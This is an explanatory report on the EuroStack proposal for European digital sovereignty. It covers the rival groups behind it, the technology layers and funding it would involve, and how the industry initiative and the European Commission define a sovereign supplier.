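# The EuroStack Proposal and the Case That European AI Firms Lack Customers

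## What EuroStack is and who proposes it

EuroStack is a proposal for Europe to have its own supply of the technology that digital services run on: chips, data centres, networks, software, artificial intelligence (AI) and data. Europe would build this supply or assemble it from companies it already has. The idea dates from September 2024. No single document defines it and no single body owns it. Two groups that began together have taken it in different directions under the same name. One consists mainly of technology companies, whose leaders want European buyers, starting with governments, to place more of their orders with European suppliers. The other grew out of foundations and universities, and its members want a large fund to pay for infrastructure that serves the public interest.

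### The terms

Engineers speak of a "stack" because digital services are built in layers. A phone app for booking doctor's appointments, for example, runs on other software, which runs on computers in a data centre, which in turn depend on chips, and a network connects them all. A company that controls one layer has some power over everyone above it, because it can raise its price, change its terms or, in the extreme case, switch the service off.

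Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet from a company that runs the machines. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. The Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank, estimates that these three hold about 70% of the European cloud market. European firms held nearly 30% in 2017 and hold about half that now.

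An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text, code, images or predictions. It stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights. If the developer publishes them ("open weights"), anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Otherwise customers must use it through the developer or a cloud company that resells it.

Public procurement is purchasing by public bodies. Open Future's *Leveraging Public Spending for Digital Sovereignty* puts it at roughly €2 trillion a year in the EU, or 13.6% of GDP. Much of that is spent on things like roads, medicines and buildings, so a rule about technology could redirect only a fraction of it. Industrial policy is a government's effort to make particular industries grow, whether through subsidies, cheap loans, tariffs or its own purchasing.

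### From a conference to a foundation

India Stack is a set of open-source tools for digital identity, payments and data exchange. The tools connect citizens and businesses with the state, and companies can build their own services on them. The first EuroStack paper, *European Strategic Sovereign Digital Infrastructures* (Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues, 2025), borrows the name and the idea of a shared base, but it covers much lower layers of technology too, "from chips to data to compute to connectivity". India is therefore a looser precedent than the name suggests. Its experience is decent evidence that shared digital infrastructure can become widely used, but weak evidence on whether Europe can build a chip or cloud industry of sufficient size.

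The starting point was a conference at the European Parliament in Brussels on 24 September 2024, two weeks after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report that traced much of Europe's slow growth to its failure to exploit digital technology. EuroStack's *Who We Are*, the industry group's own history, names five organisers:

- Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist
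- Francesca Bria, a fellow of the German foundation Stiftung Mercator
- Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal
- Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the Parliament
- Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser

The later disagreements had already appeared at the September 2024 conference. The software entrepreneur Stefane Fermigier, who took part, recorded the discussion in *Euro Stack Conference notes (sept. 2024)*. Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of the chip designer ARM, said that Europe starts plenty of companies but invests too little in them once they begin to grow. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, wanted ten times the current public investment. Several of the politicians argued for using procurement, because it gives young companies customers as well as money. Bria suggested a new public digital corporation, independent of both companies and governments,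 like the European Central Bank or the BBC.

Caffarra then gathered a group from the technology industry and drafted a pitch, published on 10 January 2025. In it, Berjon and colleagues argued that regulation could not end Europe's dependence. They wanted to pool what European companies already had, spend "significant additional funding" on industrial policy, and require both public bodies and private companies to buy European for part of their needs. The initiative no longer wants to impose that requirement on private companies and would use incentives instead.

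The other line of work appeared on 13 February 2025, when the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a report it had commissioned from Bria, the technology policy specialist Paul Timmers and the economist Fausto Gernone. *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) had the support of Stiftung Mercator, the Brussels think tank CEPS and an institute at University College London. Its estimate that the programme would need €300 billion over ten years became the best-known number in the debate and has continued to irritate Caffarra's side.

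On 14 March 2025 the EuroStack industry initiative wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Its letter, *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* (2025), lists "creating demand" first among its goals, on the reasoning that industry will invest once it can expect sales. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, in *European industry demands EuroStack to power EU competitiveness*, counted nearly 100 signatories. The initiative sent a second letter on 6 May with a white paper attached, under the slogan "Buy European, Sell European, Fund European". By then, EuroStack (2025) reported, more than 200 had signed the first letter. The initiative later reported nearly 300, and its website now gives the total as nearly 500. These totals are a rough measure of support because they mix single companies with trade associations, some of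 which represent many firms that never saw the letter.

Politicians quickly took up the term. The German coalition agreement of spring 2025 included a commitment to EuroStack. The European Parliament's support was less specific. At the September conference, Geese had proposed that the industry committee write a report on digital sovereignty, and the committee adopted one on 3 June 2025 by 63 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions. Parliament's announcement, *MEPs' proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, does not mention EuroStack by name, but describes a "European Digital Public Infrastructure" running from semiconductors to AI, in language close to Bria's. In *Success on the road to technological independence from Musk, Meta & Microsoft* (2025), Geese adds that the committee also wanted public investment to favour trusted European suppliers wherever possible,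 which is close to Caffarra's language. The compromise weakened both points. Geese reports that it left out the Greens' proposals for a commitment to buy mainly EU-made products and a €10 billion technology fund. In January 2026 the full chamber adopted the resolution, *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, which does not bind the Commission, by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions.

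On 29 September 2025 the EuroStack industry initiative published *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025), which sets out a test for what counts as a European provider and a legal route for preferring one. A month later its leading members set up a non-profit body, the EuroStack Initiative Foundation. In March 2026 Caffarra, Charrier and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Organizing "Demand Pull", Not Just "Supply Push"* that groups of private companies coordinate part of their technology buying.

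### Two groups and one name

The leaders of the industry initiative are mostly chief executives. EuroStack's *A foundation to BUILD* lists the foundation's first board:

| Board member | Company | What the company offers |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfgang Oels | Ecosia | Search engine |
| Andy Yen | Proton | Encrypted email |
| Yann Lechelle | Probabl | AI and data-science software |
| Frank Karlitschek | Nextcloud | File-sharing and office software |
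| Stefane Fermigier | Abilian | Open-source business software |
| Fred Plais | Upsun | Cloud platform for running applications |

Caffarra is the acting chair. In *Who We Are*, the group rejects plans charted by academics, think tanks and civil society, as well as top-down programmes that hand out taxpayers' money for research and prototypes. Caffarra argues in *Again*, an essay in the newsletter Escape Forward, that the public sector can be an early customer or a patient investor but does not make the products, and that there is no industry without products that customers pay for.

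The initiative was once more open to public money. The January 2025 pitch asked for more of it, and the March letter called for a Sovereign Infrastructure Fund to support public investment in capital-intensive areas such as chips and quantum computing. The change was partly a reaction to the €300 billion figure. Caffarra complains in the same essay that the figure put industry off and that the hyperscalers' allies cited it as proof that EuroStack was unaffordable. Caffarra and colleagues call the figure "a distraction in the debate".

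Yet the two sides had worked closely together. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) credits Robin Berjon, Vittorio Bertola, Francesco Bonfiglio and Sebastiano Toffaletti as contributors to its report, and all four had also contributed to the industry pitch a month before. Caffarra was one of the report's reviewers, and the March letter cited the report as one of several efforts that had grown out of the original idea. The groups now differ mainly over who should lead. Bria and colleagues treat infrastructure as a public good and ask what it would cost, while Caffarra's group focuses on who will buy from European firms.

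Many of EuroStack's first signatories sell products and services that a preference for European suppliers would favour. They include the cloud companies OVHcloud, IONOS, Scaleway and Aruba, the chip designers SiPearl and Kalray, and software makers such as Nextcloud, Proton and Open-Xchange. A small minority, including Airbus and the travel-booking company GetYourGuide, are better known as users of such services. EuroStack says that it is not a lobby and does not pay supporters for their advocacy, but the suppliers among them still have a commercial stake in the proposal.

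The companies may still be right despite their interest in the outcome. A firm that keeps losing tenders may understand them better than any economist, and American suppliers have an equally plain interest in the opposite conclusion. But the signatories of the May letter also assert that the quality of European products is not the problem, and that claim needs evidence from buyers as well as the sellers' word.

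Caffarra's dispute over the name was with Toffaletti rather than Bria. Toffaletti heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology firms that had supported the March letter and described itself as a contributor to the initiative. In 2025 Toffaletti applied to the EU's trademark office to register "EuroStack", and Caffarra opposed the application on the ground that the term was already in commercial use. The American economist Glen Weyl is usually credited with coining the word in 2024. In practice, the dispute has not given anyone sole use of the name. In 2026 the New European Bauhaus' *Francesca Bria*, a profile on an EU website, still listed Bria as leading "the EuroStack Initiative" at Stiftung Mercator, while Caffarra's foundation has almost the same title. Readers therefore have to check which group made a statement attributed to "EuroStack".

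### What the proposers want, and the question they leave open

The pitch had three aims. The first was security. Berjon and colleagues warned that American owners hold a "kill switch" over infrastructure on European soil, so a data centre in Frankfurt or Madrid is no protection if the company behind it has to obey another government. The second was growth, in line with Draghi, since almost every other industry now uses digital tools. The third was democratic control, meaning building European rules on openness and transparency into the infrastructure instead of trying to impose them on foreign companies afterwards.

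The groups weigh these aims differently. In *Again*, Caffarra says the headline mission is industrial and commercial, not saving democracy or preserving European values. Bria, who wants an institution free from corporate and state interference, puts democratic control much nearer the centre. The industry side has consistently sought a larger European share and a usable alternative, without proposing to expel American companies or make everything at home. Caffarra grants that Europe will never be able to replace the American suppliers altogether.

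Whether that is achievable depends on why the share is so small, and the proposers have given different explanations. In their March letter, the signatories blamed fragmented markets, suppressed local demand, too much research with too few products, and a lack of capital. By May they were stressing fragmentation, missing common standards and, above all, a lack of support from buyers. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Caffarra denied that capital was missing, arguing that Europeans have plenty of savings but invest them in the United States. Hauser had told the founding conference that growing companies cannot get enough capital. Both views can be true, because a continent can have ample savings while its young companies lack capital, but they suggest different remedies.

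Whether a rule redirecting purchases to European suppliers would help depends on whether a shortage of customers, capital or technology comes first for European technology companies, and for AI companies in particular. If they have good products and too few orders, the rule could set off the growth that EuroStack's backers expect. If they have customers waiting but cannot finance the data centres or staff to serve them, it would produce contracts that they struggle to fill. If their products are worse, it would make hospitals, ministries and companies pay for the difference. These shortages can also feed one another, since investors avoid firms without customers and customers avoid products that nobody has invested in.

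## What would be built: chips, cloud, software, AI and data

Whether a European technology company lacks customers, money or know-how depends partly on what it makes. An email provider can usually start serving a new customer within weeks, while a new manufacturer of advanced chips would need years and billions of euros before it could deliver anything. The two EuroStack groups disagree about who should lead, and they also have different things in mind when they talk about building.

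The Bertelsmann report, by Bria and colleagues, contains the more detailed plan. It divides digital technology into seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud, software, and data and AI. It describes Europe's position in each up to January 2025 and proposes what to add. Bria and colleagues expect spending on one layer to help the layers next to it, since a growing cloud company buys more chips and gives software firms somewhere to run their products. This helps European chipmakers only if the cloud company can buy European chips, and there are hardly any for the most demanding work.

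### Raw materials and chips

The bottom layer consists of minerals, electricity and water. Europe has metal producers such as Umicore in Belgium and Boliden in Sweden, but China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Data centres also strain the power supply, and in 2022 they used almost 20% of Ireland's electricity. Bria and colleagues propose tying funding to savings in energy and water, expanding recycling, and setting up joint ventures with resource-rich countries, including China, rather than making Europe self-sufficient.

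Europe uses about 20% of the world's chips and makes about 10%. Its most important company in this layer is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. Nobody can manufacture the most advanced chips without these machines. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP do well in chips for cars and industrial equipment.

Europe lacks factories that use ASML's machines to make the leading-edge chips that AI and the fastest computers need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips. Europe also has no rival to Nvidia, the American company with over 80% of the market for specialised AI chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its own system, CUDA, so switching to a cheaper chip can mean rewriting software. ASML's monopoly gives Europe some bargaining power, but Europe still has to buy the finished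 chips from abroad, and American export controls already limit where ASML may sell.

Bria and colleagues would invest in new kinds of chip, such as photonic ones, which compute with light, and in RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor understands. Chip designers can use RISC-V without paying for a licence, so they would not have to depend on Arm, the British design company owned by Japan's SoftBank. But a RISC-V chip that needed the newest manufacturing process would still have to be made in Taiwan or South Korea.

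Bria and colleagues also want chipmakers to form partnerships with large buyers such as carmakers, who account for 37% of Europe's chip consumption. Under the plan, half of the processors in public administration, defence and critical infrastructure would have to be European-made by 2030. That target was already hard to believe because, as they report, Intel had postponed a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg. Intel cancelled the factory in July 2025. It would have cost about 70% of the €43 billion that the EU's Chips Act is supposed to raise for the entire industry. The target also needs a definition of European-made, since a chip designed in France and manufactured in Taiwan might or might not count.

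### Networks and connected devices

Europe is stronger in networks. Nokia and Ericsson are among the few companies that dominate the world market for mobile network equipment, although Chinese rivals with state support undercut them. The operators who buy that equipment are weaker. Europe has hundreds of them, they earn less per customer than operators elsewhere, and they have been slow to invest in 5G. Bria and colleagues propose large trials of industrial 5G, aiming to reach 80% of industrial hubs by 2030.

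In connected devices, Siemens and Bosch are leaders in sensors and software for factories, while Apple, Google, Samsung and Huawei dominate phones and household devices. The proposals here are modest: simpler rules, a European trust label, and more Europeans on the bodies that set technical standards, but no European phone.

### Cloud

Cloud companies sell three kinds of service. The simplest is rented machines and storage, followed by platforms of ready-made databases, security functions and development tools, and then finished applications. Many European companies rent out machines and storage, including OVHcloud, IONOS, Scaleway and Hetzner. Schwarz Group, the German retailer, has opened its own computing infrastructure to outside customers, as Amazon once did. Bria and colleagues put the combined share of European providers at 10%, somewhat lower than the Centre for European Reform's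 estimate.

The gap is widest in platforms. Most European providers offer basic machines and often resell American platforms on top. Customers can copy their files to another company fairly easily, but they may have to rebuild an application built around Amazon's or Microsoft's tools before they can move it, which is one way bundles keep customers from leaving.

Bria and colleagues want many smaller providers to work as one large network, with some of the computing in small data centres near the users ("edge computing"). Twelve EU governments have already started on this with a joint project to develop open-source cloud software, for which the Commission approved €1.2 billion in state aid in 2023. The project funds software and services but not yet hardware, and similar projects take three to five years to deliver.

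To create customers, Bria and colleagues want half of public cloud spending to go to EU-based providers by 2030. Public buyers that chose a provider based elsewhere would have to explain why. Governments would also commit €500 million a year to European cloud services for five to seven years. Amazon has promised €15.7 billion over ten years for data centres in a single Spanish region, Aragon, which is about three times as much per year. The sums are not strictly comparable, because Amazon's is for construction and the governments' is for purchases, but €500 million a year is small for a market of this size.

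### Software and open source

Microsoft, Apple and Google supply the operating systems on over 90% of Europe's computers, phones and other devices. Europe's strength is in business software. SAP leads the world market for the programs that companies use to manage accounts, stock and orders, and Dassault Systèmes makes industrial design tools. American companies are far ahead in office software and messaging.

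The plan for closing that gap relies on open-source software, whose code is published for anyone to use, change and share. Such code makes up 70–90% of the typical modern program, and Europeans have contributed a great deal of it. If a supplier stops supporting an open-source product, another company can take over the maintenance because the code remains available. Europe can also build on existing products such as La Suite, a set of office tools that the French government develops from open-source components and that about 300,000 French public servants use every day.

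Open source has less effect on who makes money. Google controls Android although much of its code is open. Amazon made its own copy of Elasticsearch, a search program, and earned money from it without contributing to the original. If a ministry ran only open-source programs on Amazon's servers, Amazon could still switch them off.

Bria and colleagues cite a Commission study in which €1 billion of spending on open source yields up to €95 billion for the economy. Most of such a gain would go to the software's users, not the firms that write it. The study is therefore a good argument for public funding, but weak evidence on whether open-source companies can live from their sales. Public funding has been scarce so far. The German fund for maintaining open-source software received €17 million in 2024.

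Bria and colleagues propose that public purchasing favor European open-source products and, where necessary, that public services be required to use open source by 2026. Despite its name, their "EuroOS" consists mainly of a digital identity wallet and the digital euro, an electronic currency that the European Central Bank would issue. The industry initiative went further. In their January 2025 pitch, Berjon and colleagues asked for investment in a new mobile operating system.

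### AI models and computing power

AI has changed faster than any other layer since the Bertelsmann report came out, so the report's AI figures are best read as a snapshot of early 2025. Europe then had the translation company DeepL, strong industrial users such as Siemens, and Mistral, a Paris company known for open-weight language models. Europe also had Aleph Alpha, a German firm that raised over $500 million and later turned from developing its own large models to helping other organisations use existing ones.

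Computing power was the main shortage. According to Bria and colleagues, nearly all AI start-ups, including Mistral, depended on American cloud companies. Europe has fast public supercomputers, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, and the EU's "AI Factories" programme is opening them to companies that want to train models. The programme's budget was €750 million, while Microsoft and OpenAI were planning to spend $100 billion on data centres. Bria and colleagues conclude that competing directly with that spending would be neither sustainable nor prudent.

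The EuroStack proposal includes a cheaper approach to AI, called SovereignAI. Developers would train large models in Europe's many languages on public supercomputers and publish them openly where feasible. Smaller models would serve particular industries. Some would use federated learning, in which several hospitals, for example, each train a copy of the model on their own patients' records and share only the resulting adjustments, so the records never leave the hospital. The proposal also includes vouchers for small companies to buy AI advice and computing time, one of the few measures in the AI plan that would create customers directly.

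Bria and colleagues also hope that European public buyers, acting together, could push chip suppliers towards open programming tools and away from Nvidia's CUDA. But the whole AI Factories budget would come to less than 3% of the €26.3 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in a single quarter of 2024. Buyers would need to pool far more spending before Nvidia had much reason to respond.

### Shared data

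Data shares the top layer with AI. Europe produces a great deal of industrial data from machines, cars and power networks, but foreign cloud companies process and profit from much of it. Bria and colleagues want to build two kinds of shared resource.

A data space is a set of rules and technical standards that lets organisations exchange data while each keeps control of its own. Through Catena-X, for instance, BMW, Volkswagen and other companies in the car industry are trying to exchange data directly so they can calculate a car's carbon footprint along the whole supply chain. A data commons is a pool of data that many people may use under shared rules. Bria and colleagues suggest one for health data, to support genetic research, and another for cities. They would also write access to data into public contracts, so that a city could, for example, obtain the traffic data its contractors collect.

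Progress has been slow, partly because the participants' laws and technical systems differ and partly because many data spaces still depend on foreign clouds. The plan's aims also conflict, because Bria and colleagues call public-interest data a common good but suggest looking into preferential access for European innovators. A commons open to everyone would help Google as well as Mistral, while one that favours Europeans would be closer to an industrial subsidy. Either could be defended, but the choice affects how much a data commons would help European AI companies.

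### The fund and the €300 billion

Bria and colleagues propose a European Sovereign Technology Fund to pay for the programme. It would start with €10 billion and grow to €150 billion within five years and €300 billion after ten. Member states, the European Investment Bank (the EU's public lender), national development banks and private investors would all contribute. The fund would give growing companies patient capital, meaning money from investors prepared to wait years for a return. It would also try to prevent foreign takeovers of important firms, such as those of Arm and DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought.

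The first €10 billion would pay for shared services and demonstration products. An open competition, the EuroStack Challenge, would select the products, and entrants would test them in several places against criteria set in advance. Bria and colleagues use stories about three invented users to show what the layers are for. Clara, from Barcelona, visits Berlin, rents transport with her digital identity wallet, collects a prescription from a pharmacist who can see her medical history, and pays in digital euros. In the other two stories, a Munich car manufacturer coordinates production with a Dutch supplier, and a biotech team analyses genetic data across borders. Competition entrants could not deliver the identity wallet, health-data exchange and currency that Clara relies on, because governments and the central bank control them.

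The €300 billion is based on Mario Draghi's report, not on the sum of the layers' costs. Bria and colleagues read the report as calling for an extra €150 billion of digital investment between 2025 and 2030, and they aim for twice that over a decade. They may have misread it, because Draghi's headline figure of €750–800 billion in extra investment is per year, and the €150 billion for digital technology appears to be part of it. If so, €300 billion would cover two years of the digital shortfall Draghi described.

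Only a few of the recommendations have a stated cost. Cloud purchasing would cost up to €3.5 billion, quantum technology €5 billion and partnerships to run shared platforms €1 billion. Together these come to less than €10 billion, about 3% of the total, and the recommendations do not divide the rest among the layers or between public and private money. The first €10 billion would draw on existing EU programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research, so some of the total would not be new money. The total covers investment, so it excludes what buyers would spend on moving data, retraining staff and running two systems during the change.

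CEPS's *A bold proposal to build the 'EuroStack'* (2025), written by some of the report's co-authors, defends the sum by comparing it with the $500 billion Stargate project for American AI data centres, €280 billion under the American CHIPS Act for "one single layer", and €1.4 trillion for China's industrial plan. The first two comparisons are weaker than they look. Stargate is a joint venture of private companies and investors, led by OpenAI and SoftBank. Most of the American €280 billion was for general scientific research, and the Bertelsmann report itself puts the money for chip production at €51 billion.

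Jan Krewer of the think tank Open Future published an assessment of the Bertelsmann report on the day it appeared. Open Future commented on parts of the report and receives funding from the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Krewer called the report the most comprehensive contribution to the debate so far, but doubted that one fund could do so many different jobs. He thought risky research might need an agency like DARPA, the American defence research agency, whereas public services that work across borders mainly need governments to coordinate.

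Krewer also asked who would carry out the plan, since Bria and colleagues suggest both speeding up existing EU instruments and creating an independent body like the European Central Bank. He also questioned mixing venture capital, which seeks the highest profit, with public investment, which can support things that earn little, such as open-source maintenance. These doubts deserve weight because they come from a friendly reviewer. The €300 billion also isn't broken down by task, and nobody can judge whether one fund suits all the tasks without knowing how much each would receive.

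### Pooling what already exists

The industry initiative starts from products that companies already sell. Berjon and colleagues argue that Europe lacks both the capital and the time to build anything comparable to the American incumbents from scratch, and they propose "pooling and federating" instead. In a federation, suppliers keep their own companies and customers but follow common rules, so a buyer can combine their services and later replace one without disturbing the rest.

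The work would begin with a quick inventory of European software, hardware and skills. Suppliers would then agree on common contract terms and technical interfaces, which let one company's program start and control another company's service. Buyers could order from several suppliers through a shared marketplace, and new investment would go to the gaps the inventory revealed. Bria and colleagues also want a catalogue and federated services, so the plans overlap, but they differ in how much new construction they involve.

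Caffarra has since put more emphasis on the customer. In Escape Forward, Caffarra argues that suppliers will not combine their products unprompted, because they need a customer's specifications and the prospect of a sale. The initiative therefore looks for companies willing to move part of their computing to European suppliers, asks them what they need, and encourages suppliers to meet those requirements alone or together.

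Suppose that a city administration wants to replace its American office package in this way. It could buy four services from four European companies, which would have to agree on several things:

| Service | What it does for the city | What the suppliers must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Runs the other three services in a data centre | How to start, move and back up another company's program |
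| Identity | Checks who employees are and what they may open | How to pass a login to the other services and shut out people who leave |
| Email | Sends, receives and stores messages | A common format for moving mailboxes elsewhere |
| AI assistant | Drafts replies and searches documents | How to ensure that it shows employees only what they may see |

These agreements would let the city change its email company and keep everything else, and would save it from having to connect the four products itself.

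Suppose nobody in a city's administration can open their email one morning. The email company finds its servers running and points to the identity service, which is rejecting every login. The identity company blames the host. If the city signed four contracts, each supplier answers only for its own part, and the city's staff have to find the cause. Compensation might be a fraction of the monthly fee for the identity service, although the whole administration has stopped work.

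Alternatively, one lead supplier could sign a single contract for the whole package. It would answer to the city for any failure and recover its losses from the partner that caused it. It would charge for taking on this risk and would have to be large enough to bear it, which many small European suppliers are not.

Combining services also raises the chance that something fails. If each of the four works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). The city would have at least one service down for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single service. An American package also has parts that can fail, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but its customer has one company to call. The common contract terms that Berjon and colleagues ask for would need to settle who is responsible for a failure, which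 may matter as much to a city as the technical standards.

Governments have already begun to put such packages together, including La Suite in France, openDesk in Germany and MijnBureau in the Netherlands. Caffarra is uneasy about them, and argues in Escape Forward that governments should prompt companies to develop products and then buy those products, without competing with the companies.

The industry initiative calls the €300 billion figure a distraction because it prefers existing products. It argues that private investors will pay for development once a product has credible sales prospects, so a huge public fund solves the wrong problem. Caffarra's complaint about how opponents have used the figure is fair, since Bria and colleagues explicitly reject self-sufficiency.

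The cost argument is good for email, office software and basic hosting, where European products exist. It is much weaker for some of what the industry side itself asked for in January 2025, such as chip production and a jointly funded European language model.

Both groups accept limits, though different ones. Bria and colleagues expect Europe to keep relying on other countries for raw materials and on partners such as Taiwan and South Korea for chips, and they would not try to match American spending on AI. The industry initiative does not expect to replace the American suppliers and rules out creating a European Google or Meta. Berjon and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to remain attractive for their capacity and range. Caffarra's Escape Forward aims for more European cloud capacity, more software sales and AI start-ups that stay in Europe. It praises Dresden's chip factories and Grenoble's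 chip designers but sets no goal for leading-edge production. The industry plan is therefore most convincing for products that customers could order now, such as hosting and office software, and has least to offer on leading-edge chips, where Europe has almost nothing to sell.

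## What makes a supplier European or sovereign

A rule that steers orders for hosting and office software to European suppliers must define which suppliers count as European. Amazon has announced a separate cloud for Europe, and OVHcloud, a French company, fills its data centres with foreign chips. Both use the word "sovereign" in their marketing. Digital sovereignty is the ability to run, change and leave one's digital systems without another state or its companies being able to prevent it, but sellers often use the term to mean much less. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, found that European definitions share the aim of reducing dependence but leave open whether that requires European ownership or only protection against particular risks.

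### Four meanings of the word

Take a hospital that keeps its patients' records in a rented cloud. Its supplier might call the service sovereign for any of four reasons:

- Data location: the records stay on servers in Europe.
- European operation: the people who run the servers live and work in Europe.
- Legal independence: no government outside Europe can order the supplier to hand over the records or stop the service.
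- Freedom to leave: the hospital can move to another supplier, or have someone else run the same software.

A supplier can offer one of these without the others. For example, its engineers may work in Munich but take instructions from Seattle. EuroStack uses the phrase "sovereign prison" for data that sits safely in Europe but depends on proprietary foreign technology. A purely European supplier can also lock customers in by storing their records in a format that only its own software can read.

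Sovereignty is a different goal from autarky, which means making everything at home. It depends on whether a foreign company or government can still control a product after the sale, and the country where the product was made is only a rough guide to that. If relations with the United States broke down, a hospital could keep using American chips it already owned, because the manufacturer cannot easily take them back, but American software it rented by the month could stop working the same day.

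### What American law allows

In 2018, while Microsoft was resisting an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act. It lets American law enforcement, usually with a warrant or court order, demand data that a company under American jurisdiction controls, wherever the data is stored. The company can challenge a demand in court, for example because complying would break another country's law.

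Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has let American intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States and secretly compel communications companies to help. The targets need not be suspected criminals. A special court reviews the programme's rules but does not approve each target. EuroStack bases its case for an ownership test largely on these two laws. It argues that an American provider can promise to obey European data protection law while its own government obliges it to disclose the data.

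Encryption offers some protection, because the provider can hand over only scrambled files if the hospital alone holds the keys. This works well for storage and backups, but a computer normally has to unscramble data to work on it, so an AI assistant cannot normally summarise a medical record that stays encrypted. "Confidential computing" reduces this problem by processing data inside a sealed part of the chip, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American.

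The US government's power to switch off a service comes from sanctions and export controls, not from either of these laws. Sanctions forbid American companies to deal with named people or organisations, and export controls forbid them to supply certain technology to foreigners. Encryption does not help against either. A hospital therefore needs different protection against spying than against a "kill switch", but people debating the issue often conflate the two.

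European ownership does not fully protect a supplier from foreign courts. Participants in a CEPA discussion in August 2026 pointed to a Canadian court that sought data OVHcloud held in Europe. The court had authority over OVHcloud because the company does business in Canada.

### The industry initiative's test

EuroStack's September 2025 paper sets out a test with five dimensions, which a public buyer would apply in three steps.

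The first step covers jurisdiction and governance, and a bidder that fails any of its three conditions is excluded before anyone looks at its price. Every company in the chain of ownership, up to the ultimate parent, must have its legal seat in the EU or in one of a few associated countries such as Norway and Switzerland. This admits Proton, which is Swiss, but excludes British companies. Europeans must hold more than half of the final voting rights, and no outsider may hold a blocking minority or gain decisive influence through special board seats or technology licences. The provider must also answer only to European law, and neither its service nor its core technology may depend on foreign export controls or restrictive licences that another government could exploit. These conditions are meant to close what EuroStack calls the "Irish subsidiary" loophole, in which an American group bids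 through a local company.

Surviving bidders then have to give technical, operational and data guarantees:

- The service must consist mainly of open-source software, let outsiders inspect its code, and come with documentation good enough for another company to take over.
- Everyone with privileged access must live and work in Europe, as must the systems that control the service.
- All data, including logs and backups, must stay in Europe under encryption that even the provider cannot undo.

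The ratings a buyer requires depend on the use. National security data would require a supplier with the top rating on all three criteria, while health records could go to one with a slightly lower technical rating.

Buyers choose among the remaining bids based on economic contribution. This includes spending more than half of the core technology's research budget in Europe, charging no punitive fees for moving data out, and working with small firms and open-source projects.

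The test covers all four meanings of "sovereign", and a supplier that lacks legal independence fails regardless of how it does on the other three. Its weakness is that only the middle step adjusts to the sensitivity of the data, so a museum's ticketing system and a police database would face the same ownership rule. EuroStack limits the rule to "strategic" digital technology and allows exceptions where no viable European product exists, so much would depend on how officials interpret those two conditions.

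### The Commission's levels and scores

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) spreads ownership and law across a longer list. Officials grade a cloud service on eight objectives:

| Objective | Main concerns | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Ownership, financing, risk of takeover | 15% |
| Legal | Exposure to foreign laws | 10% |
| Data and AI | Encryption keys, storage, origin of AI models | 10% |
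| Operational | Local staff and skills, ease of moving | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards, open source | 15% |
| Security | Certification, control of monitoring and patches | 10% |
| Environment | Energy use, recycling | 5% |

The service receives a level from 0 to 4, which the Commission calls a SEAL, on each objective. At SEAL-0, a non-EU company has exclusive control under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but foreigners keep indirect control and important dependencies remain. At SEAL-3, foreign control is marginal, and at SEAL-4 there is none. Buyers set the minimum level. According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, the lowest level on any objective becomes the level of the whole service, so excellent encryption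 cannot make up for a bad legal position.

Bids that clear the minimum then receive a score, which forms part of their mark for quality. For each objective, officials divide the bidder's points by the maximum and multiply by the objective's weight, then they add up the results. A bidder with full marks on everything else would score 90% with either a zero on the legal objective or half marks on the supply chain. Bidders therefore lose no more points for total exposure to foreign law than for a half-foreign supply chain. The Commission says it gave the legal objective a low weight because its tender already contained legal safeguards. A sensible minimum level would also eliminate a bidder with a zero on that objective. Another authority that copied the weights but set a low minimum would get much weaker protection.

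Much of the evidence comes from the bidders. The Commission asked them 43 questions, 19 of which they had to answer separately for every technical layer. It acknowledges in its guidance that checking the answers takes considerable effort.

The European Commission has since proposed putting similar levels into law in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), though the law firm William Fry, writing on Mondaq, thinks adoption is unlikely before 2027. Level 1 would mainly require keeping data and infrastructure in the EU, and level 2 would add local operation and safeguards against foreign access and sanctions. Level 3 would exclude foreign-controlled providers unless the Commission had recognised their home country, and level 4 would exclude all of them. The Commission expects about 70% of public-sector workloads to need only level 1, and about 1% to need level 4.

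### Five hard cases

Evaluators have ruled on a real joint venture of the type in the table below. The other results follow from the published criteria, and officials could read some of them differently.

| Supplier | Industry test | Commission framework |
|---|---|---|
| American company's separate European cloud | Fails on its parent company | SEAL-1 or SEAL-2 |
| European joint venture licensing American software | Probably fails on the licence | SEAL-2 |
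| European cloud on Nvidia chips | Passes on a generous reading | Up to SEAL-3 |
| AI developer with American shareholders | Passes unless one can block decisions | Depends on the whole picture |
| European host running a Chinese open-weight model | Passes the ownership step | Probably SEAL-2 at most |

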